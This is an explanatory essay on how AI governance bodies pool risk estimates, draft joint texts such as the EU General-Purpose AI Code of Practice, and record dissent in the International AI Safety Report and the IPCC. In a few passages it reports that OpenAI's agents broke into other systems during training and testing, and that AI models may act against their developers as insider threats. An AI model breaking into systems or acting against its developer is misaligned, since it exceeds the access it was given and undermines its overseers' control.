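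The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 1% is 1 to 99 and 25% is 1 to 3. The geometric mean of these odds is the square root of 1/99 × 1/3, or about 0.058. Dividing 0.058 by 1.058 converts it back to a probability of about 5.5%.

If the body has agreed to act on any risk above 10%, its method of combining estimates can determine whether it acts. In 2023, the median forecasts of the worried and sceptical forecasters were 20% and 0.12%. The arithmetic mean of these is just over 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.7%, so the body would act only if it used the arithmetic mean. The difference between the two results grows as opinions move apart. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, prove that for two estimates both results are always on the same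 side of 50%. They can fall on opposite sides of other thresholds, and hardly anyone would wait for a 50% chance of catastrophe before acting.

Arithmetic and geometric pooling each have a property that the other lacks. With the arithmetic mean, the group's probability for an event depends only on the probabilities members give that event. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain that this prevents anyone from changing the result by adding or removing questions. Suppose the body divides catastrophe into misuse and loss of control. The first member gives these 0.9% and 0.1%, and the second gives 1% and 24%. The arithmetic mean for catastrophe is still 13%. Geometric pooling, applied to the three outcomes of misuse, loss of control and no catastrophe, gives 2.8% instead of the 5.5% it gives when catastrophe is undivided, although neither member's total has changed.

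The advantage of geometric pooling is that it gives the same result whether members update on new evidence before or after their estimates are combined. Suppose both members see a test result that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their estimates rise to about 3% and 50%, with an arithmetic mean of 26%. If the body had averaged the original estimates first and then updated the resulting 13%, it would have reached 31%. Somebody who controlled when the test result came out could therefore move the published figure by more than four points. Geometric pooling gives 14.8% in either order.

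Both methods leave the figure unchanged when all members agree. That seems obviously right, but Dietrich and List show that it depends on what the members know. If several experts each reach 90% from different evidence, the group as a whole has more evidence than any of them and should be more confident than 90%. The body should then multiply the odds, after correcting for the probability from which everyone started. The starting point makes an enormous difference:

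| Method | Result for 1% and 25% | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13% | The body wants a fair compromise, or two cases are equally likely and each estimate describes one of them |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 5.5% | Members have the same evidence but interpret it differently |
| Multiplied odds, both starting from 50% | 0.3% | Members have independent evidence |
| Multiplied odds, both starting from 0.1% | 77% | Members have independent evidence |

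The members' starting estimates explain the last two results, which can seem strange. If both members started from 50%, both have since found strong evidence of safety, so together they should be more reassured than either is alone. Members who started from 0.1% have both found evidence of danger, which raised the odds about tenfold for the first member and more than 300-fold for the second. The group has to take both pieces of evidence into account.

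Real bodies fall between these cases. Their members have read many of the same papers, but a company's employee may also know of unpublished test results. A sensible approach is to share as much evidence as possible first and then pool geometrically, because the members' remaining differences will mostly be about interpretation. If the aim is to represent members fairly, the arithmetic mean is easier to defend, and Dietrich and List accept it on those grounds. They do not think it can be justified as the best reading of the evidence, even with extra weight for better-informed members. The weights also cannot vary by topic to match each member's expertise, because the combined probabilities may then not add up properly.

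Averages can also produce a milder version of the discursive dilemma. Suppose one member gives P a probability of 90% and Q 10%, a second gives the reverse, and both think that P and Q are unrelated. Each then puts the chance that both are true at 9%. The averages are 50% for P, 50% for Q and 9% for both, but if P and Q are unrelated, the first two averages imply 25% for both. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, propose a counterpart to voting on premises, in which the group first combines the probabilities of basic events and lets those constrain the rest. If P and Q are the basic events and the group keeps the assumption that they are unrelated, it would publish 25% for both, well above the 9% that each member believes.

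None of these methods can show how opinion was distributed. An average of 13% could come from a group in which everybody answers 13%, or from one in which half answer 1% and half answer 25%, and a company that reads only the average can't tell which. The first group could probably agree on what to do. In the second, nobody holds the published view, and one camp may think an expensive safeguard is a waste while the other thinks it is far too little.

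A body can instead use imprecise probabilities, one of the methods surveyed in *Opinion Pooling*, for example by reporting a range rather than a single number. A range of 1% to 25% shows that members disagree, but it does not settle whether the risk is above 10%. One member who answers 90% can also stretch the range to 90%. Publishing how many members gave each answer avoids that problem and takes up little more space.

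### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

Members who cannot agree on a probability or a premise may still agree on what to do. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept a particular decision but disagree about the deeper principles behind it or leave them unstated. He had in mind judges, who often have to decide a case together even though they hold different theories of law.

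A campaign group might support outside testing of AI models before release because it distrusts companies. A company might support it because customers will trust a tested model, and a government might support it because it wants the results. If they had to agree on a reason first, they might never get the tests.

Agreement on a measure without agreement on the reasons for it is enough when the measure is specific and the cases are foreseeable. An auditor can check whether a named laboratory tested a model before its release date without knowing why anyone wanted the test. The agreement can also last when members change their minds, since a member who abandons one reason may have others.

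The agreement breaks down when a case arises that the text does not cover, because the members then turn to their own reasons for agreeing. OpenAI's agents broke into other systems in 2026 during training and testing, so a rule about tests before release might not have applied to them. The campaign group would want to extend the rule to models still inside the company. The company could reply that the rule has no purpose there because customers never use those models. Each position would be consistent with what that member thought it had agreed to.

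New evidence can break an agreement just as suddenly. Blocs B and C both oppose delaying the release, B because it trusts the safeguards and C because it thinks the model is of little use to attackers. B will join A in calling for a delay if a researcher bypasses the safeguards, and C will do the same if a test shows that the model gives attackers serious help. The two-thirds majority against delay therefore depends on both blocs being right, and a developer who saw only the vote would not know how easily it could change.

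## Drafting one text from many comments

After a body combines its members' judgments, someone still has to write them up as a text. Drafting a full code involves dozens of disputes like the one between the three blocs over delaying a release, and wording that satisfies one group often loses the support of another.

### One drafter and many critics

The single-text method gives all the writing to one neutral drafter or a small team. Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, created it, and President Jimmy Carter used it at Camp David in 1978 to broker peace between Egypt and Israel, as Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher’s Single Negotiating Text*, recounts. It has five steps:

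1. The drafter asks the members what they need and writes a rough text that nobody has to accept.
2. The members criticise it, explaining what they could not live with and why.
3. The drafter revises the text and sends it round again.
4. The drafter repeats this until no change would gain more support than it loses.
5. The members accept or reject the whole text.

According to *Overview of the One-Text Procedure*, the method relies on people's natural willingness to criticise, and their criticisms reveal the interests behind their positions. A company can explain why a clause is unworkable without promising to accept the revised version, so it risks little by commenting.

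Suppose 20 of a body's 30 members would accept a draft requiring an outside evaluator for every new model. Exempting models no more capable than those already on sale would win over five companies and lose two campaign groups, so the drafter makes the change, raising support to 23. Letting companies use their own staff when they can't find an outside evaluator would win over two more companies but lose four campaign groups, so the drafter leaves it out.

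The count is only a guide, because a voluntary code achieves little if the few members it loses build the most capable models. The drafter should also try changes in pairs, because trying only one at a time would end the search too early. Companies might reject a stricter test, and campaigners might reject a public subsidy for testing, yet both groups might accept the two changes together.

At the 1978 Camp David summit, the Americans controlled the text and took it through more than 20 drafts, according to an American participant quoted in *Negotiating at Summits* (Crawford, 2012). He regretted that his side never took the negotiating text seriously enough at the 2000 Camp David summit, which ended without agreement. The two summits had different leaders and disputes, so comparing them cannot show how much the drafting method mattered.

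### Rival texts and line-by-line bargaining

Members can instead submit their own texts. This lets everyone see complete alternatives, which a single draft may hide, but people defend what they have written and treat each amendment as a loss. If ten members each submit a text, there are 45 pairs to compare. Choosing one text also creates losers. When the W3C's chairs rejected the advertising industry's draft on tracking, the industry left.

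Line-by-line bargaining gives members the most control. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries this way, which makes it hard for any of them to disown a sentence later. But the process is slow, and members who settle one line before seeing the next cannot easily concede on one in exchange for the other. Clauses with majority support may also contradict one another, as the previous section described.

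A single drafter can see the whole text and remove contradictions, but has a lot of power. The first draft determines what people argue about, and a group with no time to read the third draft may appear to have accepted it. The drafter also decides which criticisms matter. Members can check this power only if they know what others asked for and why the drafter accepted or rejected each request.

### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

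The European Union used a version of this method for its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which covers models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to encourage and facilitate codes of practice (Lacourt, 2024, *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Legislators had added general-purpose AI to the Act late and left the duties for it vague. They chose a code because formal standard-setting did not suit the short timetable, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

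Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The experts chaired or vice-chaired four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. The AI Office selected them for expertise and independence, including having no financial interests, and also considered gender and geography. One of the experts, Yoshua Bengio, later became co-chair of the UN panel.

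Participants could comment through surveys and working group meetings. The companies that build the models also had separate workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October 2024. The chairs met representatives of EU governments and the European Parliament too.

| Version | Date | Time for comments | Survey responses | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 14 days | 354 | 22 |
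| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 27 days | 336 | 21 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 19 days | Not stated | 18 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None | None | 12 |

The number of commitments fell partly because some were merged, so the drop does not measure how much the Code weakened. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) contained boxes of open questions, such as when outside testing would be counterproductive. This was a good use of a first draft because it invited participants to shape clauses before the chairs had committed to an answer.

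The chairs had three weeks to read 354 responses and write the next version, which made it harder to address the comments. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they warned that a clause might be unchanged only because they had not yet addressed it. A campaign group whose suggestion was missing from the draft therefore could not tell whether the chairs had rejected it or had not yet reached it.

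### Three disputes through four versions

The disputes below are about which risks companies must assess, the use of outside evaluators, and training data obtained from third parties. The first two concern models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

| Disputed point | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
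|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | Five risks, with automated AI research now under "loss of human oversight" | Four risks, with discrimination on a secondary list | The same four, plus a duty to look for others |
| Outside evaluators before release | "sufficient independent expert testing" | Only if the company cannot show that the model adds no risk, or lacks expertise | Required "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe" | Required unless the model is at least as safe as a suitable comparison model, or no qualified evaluator can be found |
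| Third-party datasets | "reasonable copyright due diligence" before a contract | Seek assurances and check them; if they are insufficient, examine random samples | "reasonable efforts" to learn whether web crawlers obeyed a standard opt-out signal | No specific measure |

#### Which risks to assess

In the first draft, the chairs asked participants how to decide whether a risk was systemic. In the second, they published their criteria, which included that a company could assess the risk at the level of the model and that the risk was specific to highly capable models. The latter criterion comes from the Act.

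Discrimination was a poor fit, since even a simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate. But the European Commission's second draft also contained the best argument for keeping discrimination on the list, which is that one widely used model can pass its biases to many products built on it. The companies that build those products may be unable to remove the biases.

In March 2025, the chairs moved discrimination to the secondary list. In the same draft, they required companies to define an unacceptable level of risk only for the main list, so a company no longer had to decide how much discrimination would be too much. That month, several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act complained to the Commission that the move to the secondary list made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

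The final text partly addresses the complaint. Companies must always assess the four listed risks and also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. But two companies could search conscientiously and reach different conclusions about discrimination, so on this point the text does less well on the second test of coherence, which is whether members would decide the same case in the same way.

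A similar problem arose with sexual images made without consent. The chairs asked in the first draft how the list should treat these images, and in the second they put them among the additional risks. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of the social network X under a different law, after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared there. The EU has since banned AI systems that generate such images, effective 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The ban shows that legislators were unwilling to leave this harm to companies' own assessments, though it does not show that the chairs misread the term "systemic risk".

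#### When to bring in outside evaluators

Model developers objected to a strict duty to use outside testing because there were still few qualified evaluators. They also feared that such testing would become an unofficial licence to release a model. Other participants wanted it to be compulsory before release. The chairs set out both positions in the second draft and tried to specify when testing was necessary. They also let companies disagree with an evaluator's conclusions if the companies recorded the disagreement in a report to the AI Office.

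Between December and March the wording changed from "only if" to "unless". The change was a smaller gain for those who wanted compulsory testing than it appears. The second draft already required an outside assessment for a model much better at cyberattacks than anything on the market, because its developer could not show that it added no risk. The later versions required one too. Under all three, a model that closely resembled an older, safe one could be exempt.

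The more important exception is for companies that can't find an evaluator. The second draft required a company to make a good-faith effort, including an early search, and to give an explanation if it found nobody. The final version also gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of a suitable search. That makes it easier for the AI Office to check whether a company tried, though a company in a hurry may still have a reason to search badly.

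The chairs' solution resembles the exemption in the 30-member example. It lets developers avoid repeated tests of similar models and gives campaigners outside scrutiny of new abilities. It also makes "similar" the most important word, and the developer interprets it first.

#### Data collected by someone else

If the Code covered only a company's own web crawlers, the company could respect authors' opt-outs when collecting data itself and still train on data from a supplier that ignored them. Rights holders, such as publishers, musicians and film companies, therefore had reason to want checks on third-party datasets.

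The second draft would have given them the most, by requiring a company to ask about the copyright status of private datasets and whether the supplier had lawful access, then judge whether the answers were plausible. If the assurances were insufficient, the company would have had to make reasonable efforts to examine random samples, but not to check every work, which would have been impossible for a dataset with billions of pages.

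By March the chairs had reduced this to a question about crawlers. Under the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies would make reasonable efforts to learn whether a supplier's crawlers had followed robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may collect from a website. A supplier could pass that check and still have copied a pirated library, since a pirate site is unlikely to forbid crawling.

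The measure is missing from the final text. Companies must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and rights holders can still sue, but the Code no longer gives a method for checking a supplier. The drafts included boxes explaining many of the changes, but the final text has none, so a reader cannot tell from the Code whether the chairs thought the measure unlawful, unworkable or too unpopular with developers.

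### Criticism that improved the text

Some comments exposed mistakes. In the first draft, the chairs required a company's safety report to match the documents it used internally to decide on a release. Commenters who knew how companies work warned that legal departments might then insist on approving any research into risks before staff could begin it. The rule was meant to make companies candid, but it might have discouraged them from looking for problems. The chairs removed it and asked instead for the reasoning behind the release decision.

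The chairs also removed contradictions. They had asked companies to put their levels of risk on a "fixed and comparable scale", while letting each company define its own levels. In March they dropped the common scale. This made the text consistent, but two companies could now give the same danger different labels, which would make it harder for outsiders to compare the companies. The chairs could also have resolved the contradiction by keeping the scale and restricting how companies defined their levels.

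The chairs made other changes in response to complaints about paperwork. Developers objected to assessing every six months whether they were following their own safety plans, so the chairs dropped that assessment. The chairs also dropped the second draft's numerical indicators of compliance, such as the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level. Those indicators would have been easy to audit, but a company could have scored 100% even if it had chosen the levels badly.

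In March the chairs added AI models to the insider threats that a company must guard against, alongside disloyal employees, without attributing the change to any comment. They explained that a model might act against its developer while still in internal use. Sixteen months later, OpenAI disclosed the break-ins by its own agents. A drafter who only balanced members' requests might have missed the threat from models, because few groups had a commercial or political reason to raise it.

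### Access and dilution

Corporate Europe Observatory argued in April 2025 that the separate workshops gave model developers privileged access. Other participants mostly attended large online meetings, where they had little chance to question the chairs. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders withdrew that spring because it thought the drafts neglected risks to reliable information.

The AI Act partly explains why the chairs held separate workshops for model developers. Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite developers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". Developers also have to carry out the measures, and they know things about testing that outsiders do not. These are good reasons to meet developers, but they don't justify excluding the other groups. The chairs could have held equivalent workshops for campaign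 groups and rights holders, or published a detailed record of each developer workshop.

The chairs wrote in their opening statements that they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible. Their explanations of changes support this for the first three drafts. They explained much less about the last and longest round, from March to July, when they published no new draft for comment. Participants therefore had no public opportunity to criticise the last revision, including the removal of the dataset measure, before the text was final.

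Rights holders were the most dissatisfied. After the third draft, a coalition of their organisations argued that having no code would be better. After the final version, a similar coalition complained that the Commission had largely ignored its feedback and that the result favoured AI companies. The chairs noted in the third draft that the copyright section did not affect the enforcement of copyright law. That is true, but authors will struggle to enforce their rights if they don't know which datasets a company used.

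Industry thought the same draft was too strict. In March 2025, CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include large technology companies, complained about burdensome outside assessments and far-reaching copyright duties. Complaints from both sides do not prove that a text is balanced, because one side may have lost far more. On third-party data, the rights holders lost most of what the second draft had offered them.

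No published study appears to match comments to changes and measure whose requests succeeded. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the Code, and cites an essay by Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati that accuses American companies of weakening it. The three disputes give that view some support, but three is a small number, and the outcome on outside evaluators was mixed. To test the view properly, researchers would need to code each survey response by type of organisation and by request, then compare the requests with the next draft. They would also need to cover the developer workshops, since a request made there might never appear in a survey.

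### Signing all of it or one chapter

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU governments, confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. The Code creates no new legal duties, but signing it makes the Commission's demands easier to predict, because the Commission promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. Companies that refuse to sign must prove compliance another way and may face closer scrutiny, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

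Euronews reported 26 initial signatories to the Code on 1 August 2025, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. A later list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has 21 full signatories, including Anthropic but not the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Google signed but warned that parts of the AI Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

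Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the Code is optional and is explicitly intended to help companies meet existing duties without adding to them. Meta still has to obey the Act, so its objection has force only if the AI Office uses the Code to judge companies that didn't sign it.

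xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety but called the copyright part an overreach and considered other parts harmful to innovation. It must show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties by other means.

Letting companies sign individual chapters of the Code gained a safety commitment from a company that would probably have rejected the full text. This worked because different experts had written the three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, so that each could stand alone. But it makes trades between chapters risky. If campaigners had accepted weaker safety rules in return for stronger copyright rules, a company could have signed the safety chapter and declined the copyright chapter. A body that plans to allow partial signatures should tell members before they start to bargain.

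According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), a company without a model in the highest risk class may also volunteer for the safety chapter if it specifies which models the chapter will cover. Two companies that signed "the Code" may therefore have promised different things, so readers of a signature list need to know which chapters each company signed and which models they cover.

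Signatories could still interpret the same words differently, so they have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code coherently. It might settle what counts as a "similar" model, for instance. The taskforce is sensible, but it leaves out campaign groups and rights holders because they have nothing to sign, even though deciding what a disputed word means can matter as much as drafting the text did.

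### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models, order corrections and fine developers of general-purpose models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Campaigners wanted it to act quickly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

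The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One set covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The Commission has not named its recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Some of these companies may not have missed a deadline, because the Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

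Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He infers from them that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the Code has become a benchmark even for companies that rejected it, and Meta's worry has some basis. This would be unsurprising, because the law is vague and the Code is the only detailed guide to it.

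The requests apply two of the disputed clauses. A developer that skipped outside evaluation because its model resembled an older one may now have to justify that comparison. Companies also have to answer questions about copyright and training data, including some that the final Code gives them no method for answering. A request for information comes before any formal proceedings, so the requests do not show that a signatory has broken its promises, or that signatories behave better than Meta.

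The Commission has also slightly changed how it describes the duties. When enforcement began, it listed the Code's four main risks and added threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security. The AI Office may disagree with companies that treated discrimination as a secondary matter after March 2025.

### The code on marking AI-generated content

The EU used a similar process for a second code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Independent experts again wrote successive drafts for participants to criticise. This time there were two working groups, one on how developers should mark content so that software can detect it, and another on how those who publish it should label deepfakes and certain texts. The duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act and apply whether or not a company signs the code.

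More than 180 organisations were on the second code's first list of signatories in August 2026, about seven times as many as first signed the general-purpose Code. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes the duties behind the code, which cover chatbots, deepfakes and other AI-generated material. These duties affect many more organisations than the rules for model developers do, so the longer list doesn't show that the second code had better drafters or wider agreement. The subject was also easier in one respect, because an auditor can check whether an image carries a machine-readable mark. Judging whether a new model is as safe as an old one requires agreement on what to test and how much risk to accept.

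## Recording what members still disagree about

The experts who drafted the EU's codes had to settle every dispute somehow, because companies needed to know what they were signing. A scientific assessment can leave a question open. Its writers then have to decide how to tell readers that members still disagree, and every way of doing so has a cost:

| Way of handling the difference | Example | Main cost |
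|---|---|---|
| Narrow the scope | Cover the evidence and leave out policy | Readers may most need an answer to the omitted question |
| Give a range | "Between 1% and 25%" | A range wide enough for everyone may rule out very little |
| State both views and why they differ | "Some expect job losses because...; others do not because..." | A view that few experts hold can look as well supported as its rival |
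| Attach a dissent note | A footnote in which a named member objects to a sentence | Members can threaten to write one to get the sentence weakened |
| Use words that each side reads its own way | "Appropriate safeguards" | The dispute returns when somebody applies the text |
| Declare that no member endorses every line | A disclaimer on the first page | Readers cannot tell which lines anybody rejects |

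The International AI Safety Report has used all six. The British government commissioned it after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and chose Yoshua Bengio as chair. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

### Who may dissent

The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out three steps:

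1. The chair and the secretariat try to reach consensus within the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members governments and international organisations nominate.
2. If the panel's meetings do not produce consensus, the chair decides.
3. The panel sees a near-final version, and members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Under these rules, no panel member can hold up the report, and the chair cannot keep a member's objection out of it. Only panel members have the right to have an objection included, not the scientists who write the report, its senior advisers, or the companies and campaign groups that review drafts. The senior advisers to both full editions included Geoffrey Hinton, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to unfold. Readers cannot tell from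 the report which sentences either man would reject.

The rules separately require writers to explain where and why experts in the wider field disagree, whether or not anyone on the panel objects to the text.

### Ireland's two notes

The interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), ends with a section called "Differing views". Both notes in it are from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, one of 32 panel members. He first objected that the tone was too negative. He feared that policymakers might think the outlook was bleak whatever they did, and that the report would then influence them less. In the second note, he asked for future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on information, education and democracy, and the regulation that might reduce the harm. He also called the lack of material on human rights assessments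 a significant omission.

The first note was hard to act on because it didn't identify any sentence that Seoighe wanted to change. But readers learned from it that at least one government's nominee found the report too gloomy, which a general disclaimer would have hidden. The second note gave the writers specific work to do.

The next edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), opens with an assurance that AI helps people and organisations most of the time, in most applications. The interim version's opening did not include this. The writers may have added it in response to Seoighe, though other reviewers could have made the same complaint.

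His request about human rights fared worse in the second full edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" from the most capable AI and dropped the sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. They left broader concerns such as human rights and fairness to other assessments, including the UN panel's. But Tucker and colleagues later complained that the UN panel had given too little attention to harms from existing systems. A body that leaves a subject to another body cannot ensure that the subject gets the attention its supporters wanted.

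A dissent note is most useful when it identifies the disputed sentence, gives a reason, and explains what would change the objectors' minds. In the earlier example of 30 members voting on a release rule, the six opponents could have written:

> Six of the 30 members do not accept the laboratory task in this clause, because they doubt that it predicts real attacks. They would accept it if novices who did well on the task also did well in a supervised trial with real equipment.

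A company could apply the rule and know which part was most likely to change. A researcher could design the trial.

Neither full edition has a section of differing views, although Seoighe was still on the panel in 2025. Such a section was still allowed, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) web page, which officials updated in July 2025 while work on the second edition was under way. Because the rules also allow footnotes, the lack of a section does not prove that nobody dissented. If nobody did, perhaps it was because the writers had more time to deal with objections than the six months they had for the interim version. Members may also have thought that a note would achieve nothing. A body can remove some of this doubt by publishing the number of members who asked for a note, even when it is zero.

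Members can also express disagreement by leaving, but readers learn even less from this. The United States commented on drafts of the 2026 edition and then declined to back it. The 2025 edition lists a US Commerce Department official among the panel members, but the 2026 list omits the country without explanation. A dissent note would have shown whether the United States objected to a finding or to the whole exercise.

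### "Some experts" and "others"

At the start of the 2025 edition, the contributors state that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but they don't identify the questions there. They leave that to the chapters, which vary in how much they explain.

The section on loss of control in the 2026 edition, for example, states both views. Bengio and colleagues write, "Experts disagree about the likelihood and potential severity of loss of control scenarios." They describe one group that considers human extinction plausible and another that thinks AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They trace the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

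Economists disagree about the size of AI's effect on jobs partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether it will create new kinds of work. If a report records these assumptions, a labour ministry can look for evidence on both points, which it couldn't do if the report said only that economists disagree.

Some results that appear to conflict are compatible. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. Other studies found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. Both findings can be true, because older workers in the same occupations kept or gained jobs. Before recording a disagreement, a drafter should check whether the two sides measured the same thing.

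The terms "some experts" and "others" give no proportions, so readers cannot tell whether the field is evenly divided over extinction risk or whether one side has only a few vocal members. Writers can cite survey numbers, as long as they also explain how the researchers found the respondents.

The 2026 edition gives a range of possibilities for 2030: AI might stay close to its current abilities, improve slowly, keep improving at the current rate, or improve dramatically faster. Almost any member could accept this range because it rules out almost nothing. The edition also includes forecasts and four detailed scenarios to make the possibilities more concrete, but a government with money to prepare for only one or two scenarios would also need to know how likely each one is.

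The conclusion contains a less obvious compromise. Bengio and colleagues write that contributors differ on how far current safeguards and risk management will prove adequate. Later in the same paragraph, they say contributors broadly agree that risk management techniques are "improving but insufficient". A contributor who expects current practices to prove adequate could hardly call them insufficient unless the two words refer to different standards. One contributor might mean that the techniques cannot prevent every misuse today, and another that they will fail against much more capable models. The text doesn't specify a standard, so both can agree with it. They would probably disagree if asked whether a particular company's safeguards were good enough to release a model.

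The report's disclaimer has become more accurate. In 2024 and 2025, it stated that the report did not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. Read literally, this meant that none of the 96 experts who produced the text agreed with it. In 2026, the writers changed the wording to "does not necessarily represent". The UN panel's statement that no member is expected to endorse every point also allows for disagreement, but neither statement shows which lines members dispute.

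The chair can also add a note in his own name. Work on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024, shortly before OpenAI released early test results for its o3 model. Bengio added a signed update arguing that the results were evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. This brought the report up to date without a new round of negotiation. But his interpretation appeared ahead of the group's key findings, and no other contributor had the same opportunity.

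### Evidence without recommendations

The rules forbid the report from making policy recommendations. This probably made it easier for people nominated by China, Saudi Arabia, the EU and, in the first edition, the United States to advise on a single text. If the writers had needed to recommend whether governments should license the most capable models, many nominees would have had to defend their own country's laws.

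Because of the ban, readers must decide for themselves how to act on the evidence. The 2026 edition points out that keeping AI out of critical settings may reduce its benefits, while allowing it there may increase the danger if safeguards fail. It doesn't say how large the danger must be to justify a restriction, which is a question of values. It also lists ways to pay for society's defences against AI harms, such as tax credits, public procurement and liability rules, but doesn't rank them, so a finance minister gets little help in choosing.

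Even careful writers find it difficult to stay completely neutral. In the conclusion of the interim version, the writers argued that the precautionary principle implied "an urgent need to broker consensus" and to put resources into addressing the risks. This is advice on government spending, though it is so general that few would object. Ministers have more freedom in the forewords, which they sign themselves. In 2025 the British and French ministers used theirs to support "bold and ambitious action", which the scientists could not have presented as a finding.

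### Line-by-line approval at the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more control over its text. Scientists write long chapters, which governments accept as a whole, but governments must reach consensus on every sentence of the short summary for policymakers. The scientists check that each change to the summary is consistent with the chapters. If governments cannot agree, a government can ask the IPCC to record its differing view.

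The IPCC also publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, including more than 78,000 comments on its 2021 report on the physical science. Anyone who wonders why a claim is missing can check whether a reviewer asked for it and how the authors replied. Under the UK government's rules for the AI report, the secretariat must collate the advisory panel's comments but does not have to publish them.

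To keep members from reading the same words differently, the IPCC has given its terms for likelihood fixed meanings:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A second scale, from very low to very high confidence, reflects how good the evidence is and how much it agrees, so disagreement among studies lowers the rating. But "medium confidence" doesn't show whether scientists have a lot of conflicting evidence or a little consistent evidence, so authors sometimes state the quality of the evidence and the level of agreement separately.

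Fixed meanings for probability words help only if readers know them. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people to put numbers on such words in sentences from IPCC reports. Their answers were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but matched its meanings better when the probability range appeared beside the word.

An AI safety body would also need to change the scale before using it for catastrophes. In 2023, sceptical forecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and worried forecasters put it at 20%. Both groups could have signed a sentence calling it "unlikely", because that term covers everything up to 33%. For such risks, the body should publish the numbers or divide the low end of the scale into narrower ranges.

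Critics of line-by-line approval say that it lets governments remove inconvenient findings. The best-known case is from April 2014, when governments met in Berlin to approve a summary on cutting emissions. They removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that they had also deleted almost three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject. He thought the governments had a conflict of interest because they were also negotiating a climate treaty. The chapters kept the material, so anyone could compare them with the summary.

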